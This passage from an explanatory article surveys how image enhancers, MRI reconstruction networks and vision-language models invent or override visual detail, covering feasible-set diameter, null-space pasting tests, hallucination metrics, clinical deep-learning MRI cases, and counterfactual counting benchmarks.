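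"Inevitable" here means that the output would be false for some possible truth. The output may still be right in a given case, or in nearly every case. If (8, 2) occurs 99 times as often as (2, 8), a program that always returns (8, 2) is correct 99% of the time, but the diameter is 8.5. The diameter measures how large an error could be, not how often to expect one, because the feasible set contains the possible answers without their probabilities.

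### Searching a dataset for rival images

Iagaru and colleagues propose a way of estimating the diameter that does not involve any particular reconstruction program:

1. Apply the forward model to every image in a large dataset of realistic images.
2. For a new measurement, keep the images whose simulated measurements match it within the noise.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of these images. The largest is the estimated diameter.
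4. Show the two most distant images to a person who knows the subject.

If two images produce the same measurement, any reconstruction method has a worst-case error of at least half the distance between them. If a radiologist sees a cyst in only one of them, no method can determine from that measurement alone whether the cyst is there.

The estimate is never too high, but it can be too low, because the dataset may lack the most extreme members of the feasible set. It converges to the true diameter as the dataset grows, if sampling eventually reaches every part of the set of realistic images. A large estimate therefore shows that the true diameter is large, but a small estimate is only weak evidence that it is small. If only one image in the dataset fits, the estimated diameter is zero, even if many images outside the dataset also fit. If no image in the dataset fits, the search gives no result.

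### Pasting in a detail that the instrument cannot see

Another test concerns one particular detail in one reconstruction. An analyst might wonder whether a program has missed a farm in a green area, or a radiologist whether a cyst in a scan is real. The procedure is as follows:

1. Check that the reconstruction is realistic and consistent with the measurement.
2. Take a replacement for the region in question from another image, and compute the change that it would make to the reconstruction.
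3. Project this change onto the null space, which removes every part of it that would alter the measurement.
4. Add what is left to the reconstruction and blend the edges.

With the two-pixel camera, projection subtracts the average of the two changes from each of them. Suppose the reconstruction is (2, 8). The change (6, −6) averages zero, so projection leaves it unchanged, and adding it produces (8, 2), a realistic alternative. The change (6, 0) would brighten only the left pixel, which would alter the camera's measurement. Projection turns it into (3, −3), which produces the unrealistic pair (5, 5).

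If the altered image is realistic and has a different meaning, the measurement cannot rule it out, and the user should not rely on the original detail. If the altered image is unrealistic, or still shows essentially the same thing, the instrument recorded some information about the detail, so a consistent program could not have made that particular substitution.

### Digits, brain scans and satellite images

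Iagaru and colleagues first reduced handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained the same network at three noise levels. They left all the 1s, 3s and 4s out of the training images. Then they inspected the first 100 test reconstructions by eye.

Without noise, the network produced no hallucinations and even restored the digits it had never seen. No two images in the dataset had exactly the same reduced version, so each measurement identified its digit. But the most similar reduced images differed by only 0.2 to 0.4, and some hallucinations appeared at a noise level of 0.3. At 0.6 they were more frequent and more serious, and one 4 became a 9. The kernel size grew with the noise, as the theory predicts. However, the network's prior contained no 4s, so some of these errors may have been avoidable with better training data.

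The definition of detail transfer does not separate serious errors from harmless ones. The 4 that became a 9 met the definition for sizes up to 0.90 per pixel in the affected region. A 7 that the network had restored accurately also met it, for sizes up to 0.37. Someone still has to decide what size matters, which depends on how they measure distance between images.

The MRI test used more than 16,500 brain slices and simulated scans that run eight times faster by recording only part of the usual data. The dataset search failed to find a measurement that two known images could both explain, because even for the most similar pairs of scans, the measurements differed by more than noise could account for.

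The researchers pasted changes into four brain scans. They added blood vessels to one, removed some from another, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) in a third and added a cyst of the pineal gland to the fourth. All four altered scans looked realistic and had nearly the same measurements as the originals. When a standard reconstruction network received the altered measurements, its output did not show the changes, so it would have missed the cyst in a patient with that scan. The researchers also pasted in a tumour-like mass, but its appearance changed considerably when they projected it onto the null space (the image changes that don't affect the measurements). A program whose output matches the measurements therefore could not have invented the mass in its original form.

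The cyst example shows that the network would miss some realistic cysts, but not how many. Projection had stripped the pasted cyst of everything the simulated scanner could detect, so an actual cyst might be easier to see.

Iagaru and colleagues also swapped the ventricle in 2,000 scans to compare the network's errors with the half-diameter bound. The worst-case error had the same order of magnitude as the bound but rarely equaled it, because the output usually matched neither version of the ventricle. They had excluded 314 cases, including those with inconsistent reconstructions, so the comparison covers the scans that best fit the theory's assumptions.

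The satellite images came from Sentinel-2, whose sharpest bands have 10-metre pixels, and a diffusion model redrew them with 2.5-metre pixels. In one image, Iagaru and colleagues replaced buildings in good condition with buildings in bad condition. The altered image looked realistic and almost all of the change lay in the null space, so no program can tell from the 10-metre image which condition the buildings are in. In another image, they tried to remove a group of houses, but projection left a blurred patch in their place because the houses had affected the measurement. Any consistent program would have to put something similar there, so an analyst can trust that those houses exist.

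The satellite dataset contained only 179 pairs of images, too few for a whole image to have a rival, so the images were cut into more than 160,000 small patches. The search did find rivals among these patches. The diffusion model's worst-case errors on them came close to the half-diameter bound, which suggests that it produced values near the centre of the feasible set rather than sharp alternatives. Some of the rivals were far-fetched, such as one with farmland in the middle of a forest, which was consistent with the coarse patch but improbable given the surrounding trees.

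The pasting test requires a linear forward model that the user knows, so it cannot be used on a photograph of unknown origin. A person must also judge whether the altered image is realistic. Iagaru and colleagues leave this judgement to experts because they know of no general method guaranteed to recognise unrealistic images.

### Content that contradicts the measurement

Some invented content is avoidable. If the two-pixel camera reads 5, a program might return (2, 9), which averages 5.5. Unless the noise can be as large as 0.5, this output contradicts the reading, and anyone who knows the forward model can detect the contradiction by applying the model to the output.

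In *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (2021), Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues mapped errors separately for the part of an image that the instrument measures and the part in the null space. The output (2, 9) splits into a measured part of (5.5, 5.5) and a null-space part of (−3.5, 3.5). The reading alone implies (5, 5), so one can compute the error in the measured part, (0.5, 0.5), without knowing the true image. Computing the error in the null-space part requires the true image, because that error is small if the truth is (2, 8) and large if it is (8, 2). In practice, Bhadra and colleagues also count as null space anything that the instrument records too weakly to recover reliably.

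A program can be built so that it hardly ever contradicts its input. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *Trustworthy Image Super-Resolution via Generative Pseudoinverse*, trained a reversible network that splits a sharp image of a face into a low-resolution version and a code for everything else. A diffusion model then fills in only the code, and the network runs backwards to combine it with the low-resolution input. Whatever the diffusion model invents, the finished face should shrink back to almost exactly that input.

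In one test, faces were enlarged from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128, then reduced again to measure their squared difference from the input, in units of 0.00001. PULSE, an earlier face-enhancing program, had an error of 161.1, and two versions of the diffusion method SR3 had about 2.7. The new method had an error of 0.31 with seven diffusion steps and 0.06 with 100. But it was less accurate with 100 steps than with seven, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.16 decibels compared with 24.09.

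Consistency is therefore a weak guarantee when the input is small. The input here fixes 256 values per colour channel and the output has 16,384, so the program can change the face in 16,128 independent ways per channel without contradicting the input. Exact agreement is also the wrong aim when the measurement is noisy, because it forces the output to reproduce the noise. Floros and colleagues recommend their method for cases where noise is negligible or has already been dealt with.

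### Correcting the prior step of a diffusion model

Many diffusion methods enforce consistency less strictly, by a small correction at each denoising step. They use Bayes' rule in the form

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x),

where ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term on the right moves the image towards what is common in the training data, and the second moves it towards agreement with the measurement. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, argue that hallucinations can enter in the prior step, before the measurement has any say. The correction that follows may not remove them. With the two-pixel camera, a direct correction towards the reading shifts both pixels by the same amount, so it can turn (8, 3) into (7.5, 2.5) but never into (2, 8).

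Their remedy, Robust Prior Update (RPU), changes how the program calculates the prior step. The program first moves the image a short distance opposite to the direction the prior gives. It then recalculates the prior step from there and applies it to the unshifted image. The measurement correction is unchanged. Jin and colleagues added RPU to an established method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), and compared DPS with and without it on 1,000 images per task. Human readers also compared both results with the original image.

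| Task | Accuracy in decibels, DPS → RPU | FID, DPS → RPU (lower is more realistic) | Images on which most readers preferred RPU / DPS / neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, large square missing | 19.72 → 20.40 | 45.44 → 50.35 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | 17.71 → 17.84 | 33.54 → 36.61 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Faces, motion blur | 18.56 → 18.69 | 35.90 → 39.05 | 23 / 5 / 972 |
| Varied photographs, Gaussian blur | 20.41 → 20.51 | 83.99 → 87.30 | 8 / 3 / 989 |
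| Varied photographs, large square missing | 21.00 → 21.06 | 94.52 → 98.18 | 20 / 16 / 964 |

When the readers had a preference on faces, they clearly preferred RPU, but they had no preference on the great majority of images. On varied photographs, they had so few preferences that the result could be due to chance.

RPU made the results more accurate and less realistic in every row. Moving the outputs slightly towards the posterior mean would produce the same pattern, and Jin and colleagues observe that RPU's faces can look slightly smoother. So some of the gain may come from inventing less detail rather than getting more of it right. The experiment also doesn't completely isolate the prior step, because RPU changes the provisional image that the measurement correction works from.

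## How much detail do image enhancers and scanners invent in practice?

In June 2020, someone gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a face-enhancing program from Duke University, and it returned a sharp portrait of a white man. PULSE searches the output of a face generator for a face that shrinks to roughly the same coarse squares as the input. Many faces do, partly because dim light and dark skin can produce the same brightness, and the generator had been trained mostly on photographs of white people. The result suggested that the generator's prior had supplied the detail missing from the input. The search may also be more likely to find some faces than others, so we can't tell from one portrait how much the training set contributed. Floros and colleagues found that PULSE's faces match their inputs much less closely than those of later programs, so a better search might have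 avoided part of the error.

A single portrait also doesn't show how often models invent detail. To measure that, researchers first have to define invention, and their definitions differ.

### What raters counted as a change

Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, showed people an original photograph beside its restoration and asked whether the meaning had changed, yes or no. The researchers ignored differences in texture, such as blades of grass, that a viewer would hardly notice. At least 12 people judged each of 723 restorations from five programs, and they largely agreed on most pictures. In the published examples, a man on a quad bike became a parakeet, a bride became a rock and a rubber duck became a rubber parrot.

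Rocafort and colleagues chose the 723 pictures to spread evenly from very similar to very different, so the share that changed doesn't measure how often programs invent detail. Comparing the programs is more informative. SeeSR, a diffusion program with a good reputation for image quality, often changed the content. Rocafort and colleagues blame its captioning step, which guesses what the blurred input shows and uses that guess to steer the restoration, so a wrong caption makes the program restore the wrong thing.

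In *Hallucination Score*, Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) define hallucination by degree. Content is hallucinated if it could not plausibly have produced the low-resolution input. If it could have, any difference from the original counts to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as wrong. They gave GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, the input, the restoration and the original, and had it rate each restoration from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none).

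In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) count lost details as hallucinations, along with altered and added ones. They shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height and restored them with six generative programs. Each of 200 participants then rated 54 of the 540 results from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), after being told to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone. For their automatic measure, VQA-based Hallucination Assessment (VHA), a vision-language model writes short questions and answers about the original, such as the text on a sign or the texture of a wall. VHA then checks whether the restoration still supports the answers. To catch added details, it also checks questions and answers about the restoration against the original.

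### Older programs and newer ones

Both automatic measures use the same set of real photographs, RealSR. The last column shows MUSIQ, an automatic rating of how good a picture looks to someone who has not seen the original.

| Program | Method | Rating from Ren and colleagues (5 = least hallucination) | VHA from Ryou and colleagues (lower = less) | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | interpolation, nothing learned | 4.56 | 0.99 | 25.8 |
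| Swin2SR | regression | 3.57 | – | 53.1 |
| StableSR | diffusion | 3.22 | 1.44 | 65.9 |
| SeeSR | diffusion | 2.92 | 1.34 | 69.8 |
| PASD | diffusion | 2.89 | – | 62.5 |
| VOSR | generative | – | 1.02 | 70.0 |

Bicubic enlargement, which blends neighbouring pixels, scores best on both measures, but its images look worst. Swin2SR, a regression program, is designed for accuracy on average, so it tends to blur uncertain details. It scores better than the diffusion programs, but its lead is not large. On a set of 3,000 artificially degraded images, GPT-4o gave Swin2SR 3.38, StableSR 3.36 and PASD 2.54. On that set, the choice of diffusion program mattered far more than the choice between regression and diffusion.

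The comparison also depends on whether lost details count against a method. Bicubic enlargement invents almost nothing, but its VHA is well above zero because it blurs away details the questions are about. VOSR has nearly the same VHA, although its pictures look far sharper. An enlargement that loses a house number and a restoration that invents one can therefore get the same score. Participants in Rocafort and colleagues' study also marked down two older programs, BSRGAN and SwinIR. Both were trained against a second network to produce realistic texture, but on very blurred inputs they left shapes that viewers could not recognise.

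Some of the invention was avoidable. Ren and colleagues trained SeeSR and PASD further, rewarding outputs whose features in a separate vision network resembled those of the original, with a smaller reward for apparent quality. On the artificially degraded images, SeeSR's rating rose from 2.99 to 3.85 and PASD's from 2.54 to 3.74, and their MUSIQ scores rose too. Pixel accuracy fell by 0.7 decibels for SeeSR and 1.0 for PASD, but the retrained programs made fewer mistakes that GPT-4o considered serious.

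Ryou and colleagues similarly lowered VOSR's score from 1.02 to 0.95, slightly below bicubic enlargement. This is weaker evidence, because they had trained it against a fast approximation of the measure used to score it. Fang, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the design instead in *Detail Continuation over a Trustworthy Coarse Scale for Autoregressive Super-Resolution*. Their program estimates the coarse layout directly from the input and generates only the finer scales, one after another. It did about as well as its predecessor on standard measures, and they report a clearer advantage on 100 images chosen to test for hallucination.

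### Agreement with human raters

Ryou and colleagues compared their measure, VHA, with the human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. VHA reached 0.62, and its fast approximation, VHA+, reached 0.66 and took 17 milliseconds per picture instead of 101 seconds. Ren and colleagues' prompt reached 0.54, and a simple request for a rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.50. The usual measures of restoration quality did much worse. PSNR, which is based on squared error, reached 0.16, and LPIPS, which compares features extracted by a neural network, reached 0.08.

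Ryou and colleagues ran every prompt on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rather than on GPT-4o, so the 0.54 is not a fair test of the original Hallucination Score. Ren and colleagues had checked GPT-4o against 11 people who rated 276 diffusion outputs. GPT-4o's ratings were typically about as far from the average human rating as an individual person's were.

Rocafort and colleagues found a much higher rank correlation between LPIPS and their raters, 0.77. VIF, an older measure based on information theory, reached 0.81, and a vision model they trained on their own ratings did only slightly better, at 0.84. The choice of pictures probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Rocafort and colleagues deliberately used pictures ranging from nearly identical to unrecognisable, which many measures can tell apart. Ryou and colleagues used only generative programs and a single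 reduction factor, and told raters to disregard sharpness, so their raters were mostly judging differences in content between sharp pictures. Current enhancers produce pictures of this kind, so the low correlations are more relevant.

Even a correlation of 0.66 leaves many pictures ranked in the wrong order. It may be enough to compare two programs over hundreds of photographs, but would not be enough to tell whether one photograph contains invented detail.

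### The judge's own expectations

A vision-language model used to judge restorations also has a prior, so if a restoration garbles one letter of a shop sign, the model may still read the likely word instead of the garbled one.

VHA shows where this enters the calculation. For each question, the judge assigns a probability to the stored answer, and the score is

s(image) = log P(answer | image, question) − log P(answer | question alone),

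averaged over the pieces of text that make up the answer. The second term measures how far the judge would have given that answer with no picture at all. Suppose the answer is "bakery", and the judge gives it a probability of 0.9 from the original and 0.3 from the restoration. The difference between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1, and counts as lost content. If the judge gives 0.9 in both cases because it expects the word, the difference is zero and VHA misses the garbled letter.

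Subtracting the no-picture term does not prevent this, because the term is the same for both images and cancels when VHA compares them. It only helps decide which questions count. A question about the restoration counts only if the picture made its answer more probable than the question alone did. The rule is looser for questions about the original, which can count even if the picture lowered the answer's probability by a factor of up to about seven. The human ratings are the only check on what the judge overlooks.

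### Planted errors in brain scans

People do not always agree on what is hallucinated either. For *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images. The experts' agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want more than 0.60. Kim and colleagues therefore planted errors so that they knew where each one was.

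Researchers degraded 1,450 brain MRI slices to resemble scans from a cheap, low-field machine. A diffusion program then restored each slice once normally, once with errors that contradict the degraded scan, and once with errors that fit it. To plant an error, the researchers pushed selected patches away from the scan or from the true image at each denoising step, while the program's prior kept the result realistic. In the altered patches, the overlap between the tissue types in the restored and true images fell from 0.86 to 0.36. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from the normal restorations were right 50.5% of the time. But the normal restorations may also contain invented details, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart.

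Most quality measures average the error over the whole image, which dilutes a small invention. Kim and colleagues' alternative, Semantic Hallucination Assessment via Feature Evaluation (SHAFE), compares the restored and true images patch by patch and gives the worst patches the most weight:

SHAFE = Σ wᵢδᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(δᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(δⱼ/τ),

where δᵢ is the difference in patch i and a smaller τ puts more weight on large differences. Suppose one patch in a hundred differs by 0.5 and the rest by 0.05. The plain average is 0.055, hardly more than the 0.05 of an image without the error. With τ at 0.1, SHAFE gives 0.26.

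SHAFE, Hallucination Score, VHA and Rocafort and colleagues' measure all need the true image, which a user doesn't have. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained a detector that receives only the restoration and the degraded scan. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated image as worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

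| Method | Needs the true image | Planted errors that contradict the scan | Planted errors that fit the scan | Real restorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | yes | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LPIPS | yes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MS-SSIM | yes | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| SHAFE with ResNet-50 features | yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 features | yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Separate detector | no | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

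MS-SSIM, which compares structure at several scales, usually gave a better score to the hallucinated image when the error fitted the scan. SHAFE did better, but its advantage on real restorations depends on the network that supplies the features, and with ResNet-50 it only equalled PSNR. The real restorations were 300 outputs of three older programs. People had labelled them by hand, so those figures reflect some of the disagreement that led Kim and colleagues to plant errors.

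The detector does surprisingly well on planted errors for a method that has no access to the true image. Comparing a false detail with the scan can't reveal it if the two are consistent, so the detector must rely on what looks improbable or on traces left by planting the errors. Its score of 0.73 on real restorations suggests that it learned more than those traces, but at that level it would often rank a clean image as worse than a hallucinated one.

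### Deep-learning MRI in the clinic

Hospitals already use such reconstruction. Deep Resolve Boost, from Siemens Healthineers, uses neural networks to produce MRI images from faster scans that record less data. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of its use in brain MRI, where an examination consists of several sequences that show tissue in different ways. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences were at least as good as the standard ones. But new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum had less distinct outlines.

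Iagaru and colleagues cite these figures as a sign that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. But "artifact" is a much broader term than "hallucination", and in MRI it commonly covers any feature that does not correspond to the anatomy, including stripes, ghost images from pulsing blood and body parts folded in from outside the field of view. Radiologists can recognise many of these as artifacts. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, a study of routine neuroradiology, describes vertical bands peculiar to deep-learning scans, and ordinary artifacts that stood out more, perhaps because the images were sharper. When judging artifacts, its raters had no significant preference between deep-learning and conventional scans, and they found no clear case of hidden disease. The 84.8% is therefore not a rate of invented anatomy, and it is compatible with good overall image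 quality.

In two patients from the brain study, the accelerated images showed new artifacts in the temporal lobes that a radiologist could have mistaken for abnormal tissue. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there.

Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, describe a similar error in the hip of a 30-year-old man. An accelerated scan, reconstructed with the Deep Resolve Boost network, took 2:03 minutes instead of 3:03, but its images showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect. The apparent damage ran through at least 11 consecutive images, so it did not look like a stray mark on one slice. The conventional scan showed an intact joint, which Bosbach and colleagues took to be correct. But the two scans were recorded separately, and the accelerated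 one had a finer resolution, so the comparison does not isolate the network's effect. A single case also cannot show how often such errors occur.

The risk grows as the scanner records less data. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that lesions can appear or disappear at very high acceleration, and Siemens Healthineers advises users that too weak a signal may cause a loss of image features. Its software can show a conventional reconstruction beside the Deep Resolve Boost version, which helps users notice when their settings are too aggressive. Some radiologists at the hospital that ran the neuroradiology study prefer to combine deep-learning and conventional sequences in one examination. This gives them an independent image to check against but saves less time.

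## Why do vision-language models miscount what is plainly visible?

When shown a sharp photograph of a dog with five legs, vision-language models usually answer "four", though all five legs are in view and people count them easily. The image contains the evidence needed for a correct count, so this is an evidence override.

Vo, Dang and colleagues made the effect widely known with *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), which used counterfactual inputs, edited so that the correct answer differs from the usual one. They added a leg to 91 animals and changed the stripes or circles in logos, the stars and stripes on flags, the pieces on chessboards and the rows of game boards. Two other tasks used altered optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

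Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about a set of unedited pictures correctly. On the test pictures, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that would normally be right. The average is this high partly because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, which guessing gets right half the time. The models averaged about 11% on the six counting tasks alone, and 2.12% on the animals. When they received the original and the edited animal side by side, they reported a different number of legs in only 11.76% of cases, which is worse than a coin toss.

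Some of these errors may not be override. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model that loses count before 19 would fail whatever it expected. The animals are better evidence of override, because participants who saw an edited animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. When they saw it for a fifth of a second, they were right only 50% of the time, and about a third of their answers were the usual number. So people also fall back on what they expect when they get only a glimpse, but the models had the whole image.

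### Small counts and familiar subjects

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on pairs of photorealistic images made by an image generator. The first image in each pair shows a familiar subject, and the second shows it with a different number of one part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The researchers kept most counts small so that difficulty with counting would matter less. They checked every image by hand and kept 554 pairs, covering 379 subjects. Each multiple-choice question offered four numbers, including the correct count and the usual one.

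People answered 98.9% of the questions correctly on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on edited ones, while the average for 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. The human figures are majority votes among 25 people who had all passed a short test that included edited pictures. An unprepared individual would score lower, but that can't explain the 48-point gap between people and models on the edited pictures.

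The models chose the usual count on 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number on 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. If the errors had been random, about a third would have been the usual count, since each question had three wrong options. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures, the highest of the models, but only 47.5% on edited ones. A high score on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't show that a model counts, because it can get the same answer by recalling the usual number.

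The models wrongly gave the usual count in 64–67% of cases when a part had been removed and in 22–36% when one had been added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Bayes' rule may also explain the difference. Ordinary photographs often show only three of a cat's legs because the fourth is hidden, so seeing three legs is weak evidence that the cat has only three. Seeing five is much stronger evidence of a five-legged cat, because a four-legged cat can't show five legs. The edited pictures were meant to make clear that no leg was hidden, but a model trained on ordinary photographs may still respond as if one were.

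Accuracy also varied by subject, from 82% on houses to 20% on insects and other crawling creatures, for which the models gave the usual count 73% of the time. Seeing three chimneys on a cottage is unremarkable, but a spider with four legs contradicts nearly everything the training data contains about spiders. Crawling creatures also tend to have many legs, which may explain part of the gap, since accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

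Larger models did better within most of the open-weight families in CounterCount, although Gemma 3 got worse with size. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, still reached only 64.6%. By contrast, Vo and colleagues found that the larger version gave the usual answer more often in two older families, Qwen2.5-VL (68% of the time, against 53% for the smaller version) and Pixtral. A larger model may both perceive more and have stronger priors, in which case size alone would not determine which prevails.

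### Five attempts to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed the question, the picture or the model's processing to see what makes the model give the usual count. The table shows the change on edited pictures in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic name, such as "animal" for "parrot" | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
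| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch reasoning on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Since removing the name made no difference, Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the expectation comes from recognising the subject in the picture. But Vo and colleagues found that names can matter. Adding names to neutral questions lowered two models' accuracy by an average of 4.75 points, with the largest losses on chess pieces and flags. Accuracy on the animals didn't change, but it was already close to zero.

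Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise, though a leg that stays sharp can still reveal that it is a bird. Vo and colleagues got a much larger gain by removing the background, which raised accuracy from 17% to 38%. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, points out that removing the background may also make the picture easier to read. In his own test, he turned the pictures upside down, which keeps all the detail and doesn't change the correct count. He then asked models to count "ITEMs", defined as, for example, visible legs. Across 14 models and four of Vo and colleagues' counting tasks, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.7%. On animals, it rose from 3.6% to 22.2%.

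The warning told models to count only what they could see. It left people's accuracy almost unchanged, presumably because they were already doing so.

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. As it produces an answer, it combines information from the tokens using weights, called attention. In the attention experiment, the tokens showing the counted parts received 35.2% more attention in Qwen3-VL-8B when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 19.6%.

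To test whether attention affects the answer, the researchers doubled or tripled the relative weight of the tokens for the relevant parts of the image in selected parts of the network. Some settings also hid the rest of the image. The average gain was 3.3 points, or about 18 of the 554 pictures. This is an upper estimate because they kept the best of 12 settings for each model. The method also requires someone to mark the relevant parts of the image first.

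None of the five changes recovered much more than a tenth of the 42-point drop. The small gains show that recognition and attention contribute to the errors, but most of the drop remains unexplained.

### Unused evidence or poor counting?

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. The rival explanation is that the models can't resolve the parts or can't count them reliably. If they underuse the evidence, weakening the expectation should be enough to produce correct answers. If they can't count reliably, they should also fail on plain shapes, for which there is no usual number, and get worse as the number grows.

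Most wrong answers are the usual count, but this is consistent with both explanations. A model that detects the fifth leg only faintly can weigh prior and evidence correctly and still answer "four", as with the misspelled word on a poor scan. The fault would then be in its perception. People count correctly, so the picture must contain strong evidence, but the model may not extract it.

Researchers can check what information a model carries by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer. Vo and colleagues trained a probe to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The probe was right 95.26% of the time using the image encoder's output, and 89.08% of the time using the last layer of the language model, just before the answer. The model itself scored 49.71%, because it answered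 "four" for nearly all the five-legged animals.

The activations therefore contained information that separated the two groups, but the model's answer hardly reflected it. The model may still not have counted five legs at any stage. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples how to extract a distinction, and the model may be unable to turn the same activations into a count. The probe might also have picked up traces of editing, since only the five-legged animals had an added leg. CounterCount includes no such probe, so its claim about unused evidence rests on the attention results.

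Vo and colleagues' control with plain rectangles supports both explanations. The probe distinguished four rectangles from five almost perfectly, but the model answered correctly only 65.52% of the time. The model used encoded information poorly even when the images contained no recognisable animal, and it did worse when they did.

A model can miscount even when it attends to the right place. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given an Audi badge with a fifth ring, its final layer attended strongly to all five rings, but the model answered "four".

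Resolution explains little of the failure on animals. Tripling the width and height of the test images raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. Moondream-2B, a small model, marks the location of each object. When Vo and colleagues took the number of marks as its answer, it counted the animals' legs correctly 74.36% of the time, so the legs were clear enough for a small model to find. Size in the picture may matter more for logos, where the leading models scored 17.57% on shoes but 0.44% on cars, whose badges are much smaller.

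### What examples can repair

In October 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported a stronger test in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They placed up to 32 example pictures with correct answers before the question. In-context learning means picking up a task from such examples without any change to the model's parameters. Before a question about a three-legged peacock, for instance, a model might see a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot. The researchers mixed ordinary and edited pictures and balanced the answers where they could, so that repeating the most frequent answer would not help.

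With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 points on edited pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. These figures cover leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, and the direction and position of objects. Five families of models with roughly 30 billion parameters also improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points on edited and ordinary pictures combined. Wang and colleagues argue that learning the answer format would have helped equally on both kinds of picture. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was already high, so it had less room to rise.

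On leg counting, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on edited animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. The examples may have lowered its prior for the usual number, since many showed animals with too many or too few legs. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to unreliable counting, which matters more once a model stops relying on memory. In either case, an example with a five-legged dog does not show how many legs the peacock in the test picture has, so the additional correct answers must have come largely from evidence in that picture that the model could already use.

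Wang and colleagues also blocked the image tokens that identified the animal, without giving the models any examples. Leg-counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 in Gemma 4 31B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less, so having less to process does not fully explain the gain.

The rival explanation, that the models count poorly, fits better when counts are large. Examples helped less on edited animals with four or five legs than on those with fewer. With groups of eight to 16 plain shapes, examples improved accuracy at some counts and reduced it at others. The shapes showed no familiar subject that could interfere, so the models were unreliable at counting that many objects.

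Examples do not help every model. Vo and colleagues had earlier given two models one ordinary and one edited animal as examples. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, and to 60.81% when the researchers also said the labels were correct and hinted that the animal had an unusual number of legs. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, reached only 1.84% with the examples and 8.30% with the hint. Its answers sometimes contradicted the labels on the example pictures.

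Training can also help, but narrowly. Alam trained two small Qwen models on drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs. Their accuracy on edited animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, but the gains on logos, flags and game boards were smaller and less consistent.

### Newer models and reasoning

In 2026, Alam tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before any intervention, 76.7% of all answers were the usual ones. Ten of the 14 were open-weight models, so the average is a poor guide to how the leading models perform. Progress has also been uneven. When Vo and colleagues added GPT-5 to their comparison, it counted chess pieces correctly 84.72% of the time but animal legs only 4.76%.

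CounterCount tested the most recent commercial models of any of these studies, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026. Both scored below the best open-weight models on edited pictures, but the researchers had switched reasoning off. Their makers have since released stronger models. The average of 49.5% therefore describes answers given without reasoning by models that are no longer the best, and the size of the effect in the strongest current models with reasoning on is still unknown.

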